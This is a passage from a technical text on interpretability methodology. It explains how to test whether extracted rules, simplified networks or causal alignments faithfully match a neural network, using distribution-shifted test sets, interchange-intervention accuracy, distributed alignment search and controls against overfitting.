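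A shifted set must therefore include inputs for which the network's outputs differ from one another. In this domain, the only input with output 1 is 1 1 1, which is familiar, so the experimenter has to add it to the set. The last column shows a set of three inputs on which only the correct function gets a perfect score.

*Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how networks train, warns that validating explanations only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends stress-testing them on out-of-domain inputs. Different ways of getting such inputs catch different faults.

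### Holding out the tails

The easiest way to get a shifted test set is to sort the existing inputs by some feature and test the heuristic on the extremes. Eshbaugh did this with Californian house prices, scoring a linear copy of a network on the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes and the 10% with the highest. The copy's R² against the network held up in the high-income tail but fell to 0.289 in the low-income tail, where, according to Eshbaugh, the network is highly nonlinear. The network's outputs may vary little within such a narrow slice, and R² can then fall even if the errors have not grown. Reporting the mean squared difference as well shows whether they have.

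In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained networks on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of three clinical data sets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, and kept the rest as the tail. An input counted as "middle" only if all its continuous features lay in the middle of their ranges. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to vary and recombine rule lists, favouring those whose outputs best matched the network's.

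The search therefore used agreement, but the published scores must be accuracies against the true labels. The network has its own column in the results, with values such as 0.759, and its agreement with itself would always be 1. Since each task has two possible answers, the accuracies of the network and the heuristic still put limits on their agreement, which the last column below shows.

| Data set and middle share | Network correct in tail | Rules correct in tail | Possible agreement in tail |
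|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 67–85% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 83–95% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92–95% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 61–95% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 59–90% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 58–86% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39–99% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 40–99% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 43–99% |

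In the first row, the rules and the network disagreed on at least 15% of tail inputs. On the middle data of the same split, the network was right on every test input, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their rate of agreement with the network. Agreement therefore fell from 94.7% on the middle data to at most 85% on the tail. The diabetes figures are compatible with almost any level of agreement.

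The rules were more accurate than the network in seven of the nine tails, so they must have disagreed with it on some cases there. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules had captured general principles, which may be true of the diseases. But a hospital that read the breast cancer rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would be misled about at least one in seven of them.

It is also doubtful how much of the improvement came from the network. Rules evolved directly on the true labels scored 89.2% in the same tail. A version with a length penalty reached 92.5% with an average of only 1.5 conditions per rule set, so its disagreement with the network was at least 16.6%. The evolutionary search already computes agreement, so someone would only need to run that calculation on the tail to get the missing measurement.

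### Changing length, depth or composition

For sequences, the natural shift is to longer or differently structured inputs. Huang and colleagues scored their programs on strings up to three times as long as the training strings. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had devoted an earlier paper, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, to such shifts. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions back.

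They built separate test sets from sentences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, from sentences with new patterns, and from sentences with deeper nesting. They then simplified the network's second attention layer, which decides what to draw on by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. Their three simplifications were:

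- keeping only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most
- replacing each query or key with the nearest of a limited set of cluster centres
- putting all attention on the single highest-scoring position

The first two depend on data, and Friedman and colleagues computed them from 1,000 training sentences. The results are simplified networks rather than rule lists, but researchers often base their explanations on such networks, so it also matters how faithfully these reproduce the original network's behaviour.

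A simplified network that kept only four directions gave the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of cases with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version differed from it considerably, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have predicted failures that did not happen. A simplified version can also be more accurate than the original. One that put all attention on a single position matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

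Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code, which they then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was consistently lower in the unseen languages, though more deeply nested Java caused no discernible drop. The gap was widest where the network had to copy precisely. When they simplified one attention component, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. These percentages exclude characters that the original network predicted incorrectly.

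Two explanations seem possible. A simplification fitted to familiar data may lack directions that the network uses on other data, in which case refitting it on shifted data should help. Or the simplification may drop a feature because it accounts for so little of the variation in the activations, even though the network relies on it for hard cases, and refitting might not fix that. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only small networks with one component simplified at a time.

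Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine the first explanation in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They study dictionaries, which are learned lists of directions that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries, and argue that a shift in the inputs rotates the directions the network uses. In the simplest case, the dictionary has one direction and the activations all lie along another, 30 degrees away. Projecting the activations onto the dictionary's direction then loses sin² 30°, or a quarter, of their squared length. For larger dictionaries, Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as a distance between two subspaces and prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of the squared distance.

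Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and refits it, using unlabelled activations from shifted inputs. They report that it matches or beats full retraining on the shifted data in tests of causal faithfulness. The proofs concern the loss from projection, so only the experiments support this comparison. The adapted dictionary is a new heuristic, and the inputs used to adapt it are now part of its extraction data, so evaluators need fresh shifted inputs to score it fairly. A good score would not show that the original dictionary was sound.

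### Sampling the input space at random

Drawing each feature independently breaks every correlation in the data. In the three-bit example, a and b would differ in half of these inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of attacks that copy decision trees and forests by querying them, measured fidelity in two ways and found the same trends with both. It preferred the measure that better reflects how well a copy mimics its target over the whole input space.

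For networks, the two kinds of sample may give different results. Random sampling produces impossible inputs, such as an adult two metres tall who weighs 20 kilograms, and a heuristic that fails only on those may still be good enough. Random sampling also tends to produce lopsided outputs. For example, only about 1.6% of random strings of 20 parentheses are properly nested.

Kodavanti and colleagues extracted rules using random inputs, drawing each feature from within its observed range and recording the network's answers. On the middle data of the 80% breast cancer split, these rules agreed with the network 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for rules evolved on real inputs. They suspect that random inputs led the search to fit the network in regions with little training data, where the network is inaccurate. If so, the rules could match the network better over the whole input space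 but worse on real patients. Scoring both rule sets against the network on both random and real inputs would show whether this is true.

### Inputs on which rival heuristics disagree

Random samples and inputs from the tails of the distribution separate rival heuristics only by luck. It is more efficient to write down the rivals first and then look for inputs on which their predictions differ. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) provides the template for this with HANS, a set of test sentences for networks that judge whether one sentence implies another.

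"Right for the Wrong Reasons" examines three shortcuts that networks may use. The broadest is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The other two apply only when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, or a complete grammatical unit of it. In MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the broadest shortcut and 261 contradicted it. A network using it would therefore be right on 89% of the examples where it applies, and ordinary test data would give little sign of the shortcut.

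For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs of sentences from each template. In one pair where the shortcut fails, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They chose words that made both sentences plausible, so that the networks couldn't use plausibility to guess the answer. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the relevant constructions.

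All four networks tested had scored well on MNLI. On HANS, they nearly always answered "implied". Where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, the networks' accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

McCoy and colleagues report accuracy, but on templates where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, its agreement with a network is one minus the network's accuracy. The broadest shortcut agrees with the language model BERT on 100% of pairs that swap subject and object, but on only 61% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". The shortcut is clearly not a complete description of BERT, and an average over templates would hide the difference between these two results.

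HANS has the same weakness as Rule A's perfect score. The shortcuts answer "implied" on every pair in the set, so a network that always answered "implied" would match them completely. Only the networks' good results on MNLI rule this out. The following procedure accounts for this weakness.

1. List the rival heuristics. Include a rule that always gives the network's commonest answer.
2. Find inputs on which the rivals differ. A program can list them all if the domain is small enough to check exhaustively, and templates serve for larger ones.
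3. Balance the set so that the network gives each answer reasonably often, and hold other cues constant.
4. Run the network and record which rivals match it on each input.
5. Report the results by template, with the share of inputs on which no rival matches.

The last step matters because the list of rivals may be incomplete, as it was in a recent counterpart to HANS. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting. They tested the transformers on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(". The rules would disagree on only about 16% of random strings of length 20.

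Every network was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, most networks followed one of the two expected rules, and for those with two or three layers, which rule they followed depended partly on the random start. A third group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the strings they correctly rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar inputs but not on new ones. No heuristic fitted to behaviour on familiar strings would have revealed it. Li and colleagues found it by comparing the networks' answers across all the test strings, because a single accuracy figure would have looked like an uneven mixture of the two expected rules.

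Their test set is also one-sided because the nesting rule rejects every string in it. A network that rejected anything unfamiliar would therefore count as following that rule.

The study also shows that tests of mechanism need shifted inputs. When Li and colleagues forced the networks to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the test strings changed substantially, rising in some networks and falling in others. An experimenter who used only familiar strings might conclude that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

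Both HANS and the parentheses involve yes-or-no answers, but rival heuristics can also be compared on how well they predict a number. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Here 110 cm has the larger number, but 1.2 m has the larger unit. They fitted linear formulas to the model's preference, measured as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, and computed each formula's R² on held-out questions. They did this once for all questions and once for those where the two quantities differ by a factor of less than about 1.6, which is where such conflicts matter. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

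| What the formula uses | R², all questions | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference after converting units (log scale) | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Differences in number and in unit, as separate quantities | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The exact difference seems to describe the model reasonably well over all questions, but on close comparisons it explains almost nothing, while the crude cues still predict most of the variation. This contrast is a little unfair to exact conversion, because the converted difference barely varies among close comparisons, so a linear fit on it can explain little. The middle row has much the same problem although it uses the same two cues as the last row, so part of the last row's advantage must come from treating the cues as all-or-nothing. Even so, the last row shows that the model's preferences in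 close cases follow a pattern, and Sasaki and colleagues found similar results with other models and units.

### The stated domain and its edge

If an author says that the extracted rules apply only to adult patients, failures on children do not refute the author's claim. Such a limit is legitimate if the author states it before the test and anyone can check from the input whether it applies. A rule said to hold "in typical cases" has no checkable limit, because any failure can be called untypical.

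The intended use may still call for tests beyond the stated domain. If the network will be used on children, its operators need to know that the rules don't cover them, even though the author never claimed they did. Claims about mechanism also apply to more inputs than claims about behaviour. Saying that the three-bit network follows Rule D's steps means predicting its output on all eight inputs, no matter which four the data contained.

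It seems unreasonable to demand that a heuristic match its network on every input. Far from the training data, a network's behaviour may depend on accidents such as its random initialization, and may have no short description. The programs of Huang and colleagues that match their networks only up to length 50 are still useful if that limit is stated. Li and colleagues compare such limits to the tolerances that engineers specify for an instrument.

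To find where the heuristic stops matching the network, the experimenter picks a measure of how far an input lies from the familiar ones, such as length, nesting depth or distance from the middle of the data, and reports agreement in bands of that measure. Each band's result should include the number of inputs and the mix of the network's answers. Sasaki and colleagues used 18 bands of about 278 questions each to plot their models' accuracy. With that many inputs, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of about six points either way, so a drop of three or four points between neighbouring bands is weak evidence of a real change.

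*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) handles this noise more systematically. It tests whether a circuit, a subset of a network's components said to perform a task, stays faithful on a different variant of the task. For each variant, it resamples the test set twice and measures how much the two faithfulness scores can differ from sampling alone. This is the variant's noise floor, and the median across variants was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer counts as failed only if the circuit scores below one found directly on the new variant by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

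An average within a band can still hide a failure that occurs only on one kind of input, so the report should also describe the failing inputs in words when they have something in common. For Rule B, the report would give the two agreement figures and add that the rule wrongly predicts 1 when a and c are on and b is off.

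## Interchange interventions and their accuracy score

Rules C and D always give the same answers, so only a test of the hidden unit h can distinguish them. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter copies the value of h from one run of the network into another and observes the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define a score that measures how often the output after such a swap matches the heuristic's prediction.

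### One swap, step by step

1. Choose an intermediate variable in the heuristic. Call it x. In Rule C, x is a AND b, and in Rule D it is b AND c.
2. Align x with a part of the network, in this case h.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record h.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite h with the recorded value, and let the later layers compute the output.
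5. Make the same swap in the heuristic, by computing x on the source and using that value in the run on the base.
6. Compare the two outputs.

Suppose the base is 1 0 1 and the source is 0 1 1. The value of h is 1 on the source. The base has a = 1, so the network outputs 1 after the swap, although it normally outputs 0 for 1 0 1. Rule D takes b AND c = 1 from the source, combines it with the base's a, and correctly predicts 1. Rule C takes a AND b = 0 from the source and wrongly predicts 0.

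Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the two outputs match:

IIA = (1/|P|) Σ [network's output after the swap = heuristic's output after the swap]

The sum runs over all pairs of base and source in a set P, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the strict definition, P contains every ordered pair of inputs. Large domains have too many pairs to test, so experimenters usually sample them. If the heuristic has two variables, a swap can fill each from a different source, which multiplies the number of combinations again.

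When the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces a value with itself, so the network and the heuristic both give their ordinary answers. The IIA over these pairs is the agreement described in the earlier sections, and all the evidence about mechanism comes from pairs whose inputs differ.

The test does not require knowing which activation stands for which value of x. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a way to locate variables in a network, states explicitly that the experimenter only has to specify which part to modify and how. This is convenient in a large network, where nobody knows in advance what an activation of 0.37 means. It also means that a high IIA does not show what else the part may store.

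### The score over all 64 pairs

The three-bit network has 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs. The table shows the number of matches for Rules C and D, with Rule A as a baseline.

| Heuristic | All 64 pairs | 8 pairs with base = source | 12 pairs where the swap changes the network's output | Kappa, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule D | 64 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Rule C | 52 | 8 | 6 | 1/7 |
| Rule A (always 0) | 56 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

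Rule C's IIA is high, at 52/64 or 81.25%, but a baseline that always outputs 0 scores 87.5%, because the network outputs 0 after 56 of the 64 swaps. Rule C and the network each output 1 after 8 swaps, so the agreement expected by chance is (1/8)² + (7/8)² = 0.78125. Kappa is therefore (0.8125 − 0.78125) / (1 − 0.78125) = 1/7.

Most of Rule C's matches come from swaps that have no effect. The network's output changes on only 12 pairs, and on those Rule C is right half the time, no better than the baseline. A random sample of pairs would contain about four swaps with no effect for every one that changes the output. Testing only swaps that change the output would give a perfect score to a heuristic that always predicts a change. The sample should include both kinds of swap, with a separate score for each.

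A toy example from Geiger and colleagues also scores 81.25%, but for a different reason. Their network computes the AND of two inputs, and the heuristic has one variable per input, each aligned with one hidden unit. The network outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1. The other input also slightly affects each unit, so the first unit is 0.5 when both inputs are true but 0.45 when only the first is true. If an experimenter copies 0.45 into a run where the second unit is 0.55, which creates a pair of activations that no ordinary input produces, the sum is exactly 1 and the network outputs "false", while the heuristic predicts "true".

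Six of the 32 swaps in this example fail, and kappa is 1/3. The heuristic describes the network almost correctly, because a single training step that penalised mismatched swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answer to any input. Rule C, however, is wrong about what h stores. The raw score is the same in both cases, so judging how serious the failures are requires examining the failed swaps.

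### Searching for the alignment

The three-bit network has only one hidden unit, so no search was needed. In larger networks, experimenters used to try many groups of units and keep the one with the highest IIA. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with network size, and the variable may not correspond to any group of units.

In the first section's example, two units hold two input bits rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose the network outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) produces activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the input (1, 1) produces 0.60 and 1.28. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first unit's activation from source to base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". A heuristic that stores the two inputs separately predicts "true", because both inputs are 1 after the swap. If the experimenter first rotates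 the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true", as the heuristic predicted. The first swap failed because it replaced a single unit, while the network stores each input across both units.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning the rotation, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network and the heuristic stay fixed. For each of many input pairs, the method rotates both sets of activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to move the network's output towards the heuristic's prediction.

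They tried it on small networks that take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. This is the task with pairs of shapes from the first section. The scores below are the best IIAs for the first hidden layer.

| What the heuristic stores | Learned rotation | Search over groups of neighbouring units | Unit alignment closest to the rotation |
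|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Someone who searched only over units would have rejected a heuristic that fits perfectly. The learned scores are biased upward because they were computed on the same pairs used to train the rotation. But even with training, the last heuristic scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the method could not fit every heuristic. By the third layer, scores for the first heuristic had also fallen to about 50%, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

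A second experiment used BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The heuristic stores whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. It reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. Geiger and colleagues then trained a further rotation inside the part aligned with the word relation, and found that this part split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into one piece for each word's identity. At that point, BERT was still storing the two words separately, not the relation between them. The same check on the equality networks gave scores near 0.5, so those networks do seem to store the comparison itself.

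A perfect IIA therefore supported a misleading description of BERT. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so a part that stores more than the heuristic's variable can pass the test. At the extreme, an experimenter can swap the whole activation vector. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calls this a rather crude baseline, because a single vector in a language model probably carries many variables.

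### Four algorithms for Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. In the original method, the experimenter must choose how many coordinates to swap, and each of Alpaca's layers has 4,096. Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns this number together with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

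The prompts told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and searched Alpaca for the variables of each. The last column below is calculated like kappa, by dividing the gain over a random rotation by the largest possible gain.

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Share of possible gain |
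|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount exceeds the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.80 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.72 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The two bounds as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.30 |

Much of the respectable raw score of each of the last two algorithms can be obtained without any learned alignment. From the first two rows, Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks each bound separately and combines the results. That seems the best reading of the four, with some qualifications. Each score is the highest found across many token positions, seven layers and three random starts. A heuristic with one variable also has fewer ways to be wrong than one with two, so the slightly higher score in the first row is no reason to think that Alpaca ignores the upper bound.

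The low score for the interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search covered only positions from the first digit of the amount onwards, and the bounds come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could store the bounds at those earlier positions and use them later. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not prove a structure is absent.

All four algorithms always give the right answer, so they mispredict Alpaca's output on about 15% of prompts even before any swap. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-variable algorithm reached an IIA of at most 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. A heuristic that predicted the errors would test this directly and could in principle reach 100% accuracy.

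Distributed alignment search remains in use. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Meta's language model Llama calculates with cyclic concepts.

### Heuristics that fit only some inputs

An IIA of 70% could come from a description that is right in most cases or from one that is misleading throughout. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and explore whether a network processes different inputs in different ways.

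Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. Each of their heuristics stores either a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the full sum. They searched for the stored quantity in each of the model's 12 layers, using 256 coordinates. Up to layer 4, the heuristics that store a single number were accurate, and by layer 11 only the full sum was. In the layers between, every partial description fitted some swaps and failed on others. X + Y did better than X + Z or Y + Z, which they attribute to the order in which the model reads the numbers, since GPT-2 can use X but not Z while it processes Y.

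The full sum scored 100% in every layer, even the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. If the swapped coordinates carry everything the output depends on, the network will give the source's answer after the swap, as this heuristic predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this heuristic the trivial model. In the three-bit network, the equivalent heuristic stores the final answer and is aligned with the output unit. It would score 64 of 64 without describing any step of the computation.

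They propose assigning each input to one of several heuristics and leaving the rest to the trivial model. They define the strength of the combination as the share of inputs not left to the trivial model. To find the groups, they score two swaps for every pair of inputs, using each input once as the base. For each heuristic, they start with the inputs that succeed in the most swaps and add others until the group's average score would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its heuristic, then repeat the process on the remaining inputs.

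Combining heuristics helped most when the threshold for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was strict. On a task with 64 logical formulas, no single heuristic covered more than half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every single heuristic already covered all the inputs, so combining them could not increase coverage.

These gains need confirmation on fresh inputs, because the search selects inputs using the same swaps that count towards the threshold. The search also produces a list of inputs for each heuristic, so nobody can tell which heuristic applies to a new input until someone finds a condition that describes the list, such as "X is at most 3". The threshold covers only swaps within a group, so swaps between groups never count against the combination.

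*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for subsets of inputs among which every swap succeeds. Such a subset can be little evidence for a heuristic. In the three-bit network, every swap among 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 0, 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 comes out as Rule C predicts, and no larger set of inputs has this property. But h and (a AND b) are both 0 on all five inputs, so each swap replaces a 0 with a 0. A subset should count as evidence for a heuristic only if it contains swaps that change the output.

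### How much of the fit comes from the alignment

A learned rotation is already flexible, with 16.8 million adjustable numbers in Alpaca's case. The theory behind the test allows any reversible function of the activations to serve as an alignment, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways no rotation can isolate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without the restriction to rotations, any network fits any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, chiefly that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output.

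Roughly speaking, an alignment function of unlimited flexibility can identify the input from the network's activations and compute the algorithm's variable from it. After the swap, it can output whichever activations make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The alignment function is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network contributes almost nothing.

Their experiments confirm this. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Untrained language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on it. So did the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task. On the equality task, random networks exceeded 80%, and the first-layer advantage that Geiger and colleagues had found disappeared.

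More encouragingly, simpler alignments were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so the complexity of the alignment seems to carry information about the network. But there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and this difficulty gives the paper its title.

Pairs with the same base and source offer some protection here. The swap changes nothing, so a reversible alignment returns the original activations and the network gives its ordinary answer, however flexible the alignment is. If the heuristic solves the task and the network cannot, the network must therefore fail on some of these pairs. Results on these pairs can be reported separately with no extra work.

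In 2025 Sutter and colleagues wrote that restricting alignments to linear functions avoids the problem of every heuristic fitting every network. A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), found that linear alignments can mislead too. It imagines a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and adds a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no connections to later layers, so it cannot change the model's behaviour. The paper then tests the absurd heuristic that a woman takes the plural verb "are" and a man takes "is".

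In a made-up example of how this can pass, the extra unit is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and a second direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model chooses "are" whenever the value on the second direction is above 0. The heuristic's variable is aligned with the line halfway between the two directions. "The man" has activations (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1). Copying the position along that line from the woman to the man adds 3 to both of the man's values and gives (0, 2), so the model chooses "are", as the heuristic predicts. The reverse swap gives (0, −4), so the model chooses "is", which the heuristic also predicts.

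Every swap between a man and a woman in this example succeeds, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. A swap between two women would show that the heuristic is wrong, because the model would still choose "is". Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations.

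An earlier dispute concerned a case that is harder to detect because the heuristic predicts all the ordinary outputs correctly. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can act through dormant pathways. Suppose a unit u stores x but no later layer uses it, and a unit d is 0 on every ordinary input, though changing it would affect later layers. The network actually computes x somewhere else. If an experimenter aligns x with the direction halfway between u and d, then copying from a source with u = 1 into a base with u = 0 sets both units to 0.5. This activates d, which may push the output in the predicted direction. The swap would then succeed even though it acts at a place that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

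In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it, that an intervention is not at fault merely because it uses directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues also argued that the resulting explanation still predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to manipulate it. This is a good answer for someone who wants to steer the network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which parts produce its ordinary outputs, because deleting u in the example would leave all those outputs unchanged.

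One way to check is to swap the two components separately. In the example with u and d, neither swap alone changes the output, because d is 0 in both runs and no later layer uses u. The check also reveals the problem in the gender example when both subjects are singular. The components are harder to separate in a large network, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that even defining when two directions operate independently is difficult.

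### Several perfect scores on one network

Even without flexible alignments, more than one heuristic can have a perfect IIA for the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every group of units. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

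They repeated the experiment with other logical functions and with hidden layers of two to five units. Among networks with at least one perfect alignment, the median number rose from 8 in the smallest networks to about 3,700 in the largest. Fewer than 2% of all trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. The number of perfect alignments fell as networks learned more functions at once, until they had four to compute.

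Some of this multiplicity is harmless. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on unchanged, both layers hold the value, but the study counts the two locations as conflicting explanations. Perfect scores for two different algorithms are more troubling, because an IIA of 1 then gives no reason to prefer either. The small size of the task may be part of the cause. Apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, XOR has only four input combinations and therefore 16 ordered pairs, which are too few to rule out many explanations. The drop in networks with more functions is consistent with this.

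Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They think this view also settles the dispute over dormant pathways, once each side states what it wants from an explanation. Those who want a single explanation could prefer the simplest, but simplicity did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments. A stricter test would require the heuristic to account for all of the network's internal states, including those the heuristic leaves out. They concede that large models may not have the same problem, but anyone who relies on that should show why the problem would disappear.

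The practical consequence is modest for the three-bit network, where Rule D's score of 64 out of 64 rules out Rule C with x stored in h and shows that h works as described in Rule D. In a network with thousands of units, an untested algorithm might match even a perfect score, so comparing several candidates, as in the Alpaca study, is more informative than a single high score.

### Controls

The pairs used to score an alignment must be new, and preferably so should the inputs in them, because a new pair can still combine two inputs already used in the search. A different kind of input is a harder test. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, then applied it unchanged to prompts with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the original bounds and 0.95 on the new ones. For the two-variable algorithm, the best IIA was 0.83 both when they added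 irrelevant text to the prompts and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

Replacing the learned rotation with a random one shows how much of a score comes from the mix of answers. At one location in Alpaca, this replacement lowered the IIA of the two-variable algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53. The control can't detect overfitting, because the random rotation is untrained.

Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights addresses overfitting. Wu and colleagues did this with a copy of LLaMA, the model Alpaca is based on, with randomised weights. The best alignments reached 69%, close to the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score, and fell to 0% on the changed prompts. In the equality experiment, the search could not raise the IIA of small random networks, but it raised IIA increasingly well as the hidden layer became far larger than the input.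 Geiger and colleagues present this as a check that the search cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The same result shows that wide networks offer more random structure to exploit, so the control is most important for large models.

Experimenters should also fix the type of alignment and the number of coordinates before the search, and use the same settings for every rival heuristic. If a curved alignment succeeds where a rotation fails, it should also score higher than the same curved alignment on a random network. Including the trivial model among the rivals shows whether the swapped part just contains the whole answer.

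By the rule in the section on held-out inputs, n matches without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n, but this rule assumes independent draws. All ordered pairs of 100 inputs make 10,000 swaps, but each input takes part in 199 of them, so one unusual input can affect many results and the sample provides much less evidence than 10,000 independent swaps. Drawing two fresh inputs for every pair avoids this. The rule also fails if the experimenter stops as soon as the score looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluations of causal claims that remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops.

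## Causal scrubbing and the share of loss recovered

An interchange intervention changes one part of the network and leaves the rest as it was in the base run, so it reveals little about the parts that the heuristic leaves out. Causal scrubbing tests those parts too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If a heuristic is right, many of the network's activations should be interchangeable. The experimenter exchanges as many as the heuristic allows, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network does its task.

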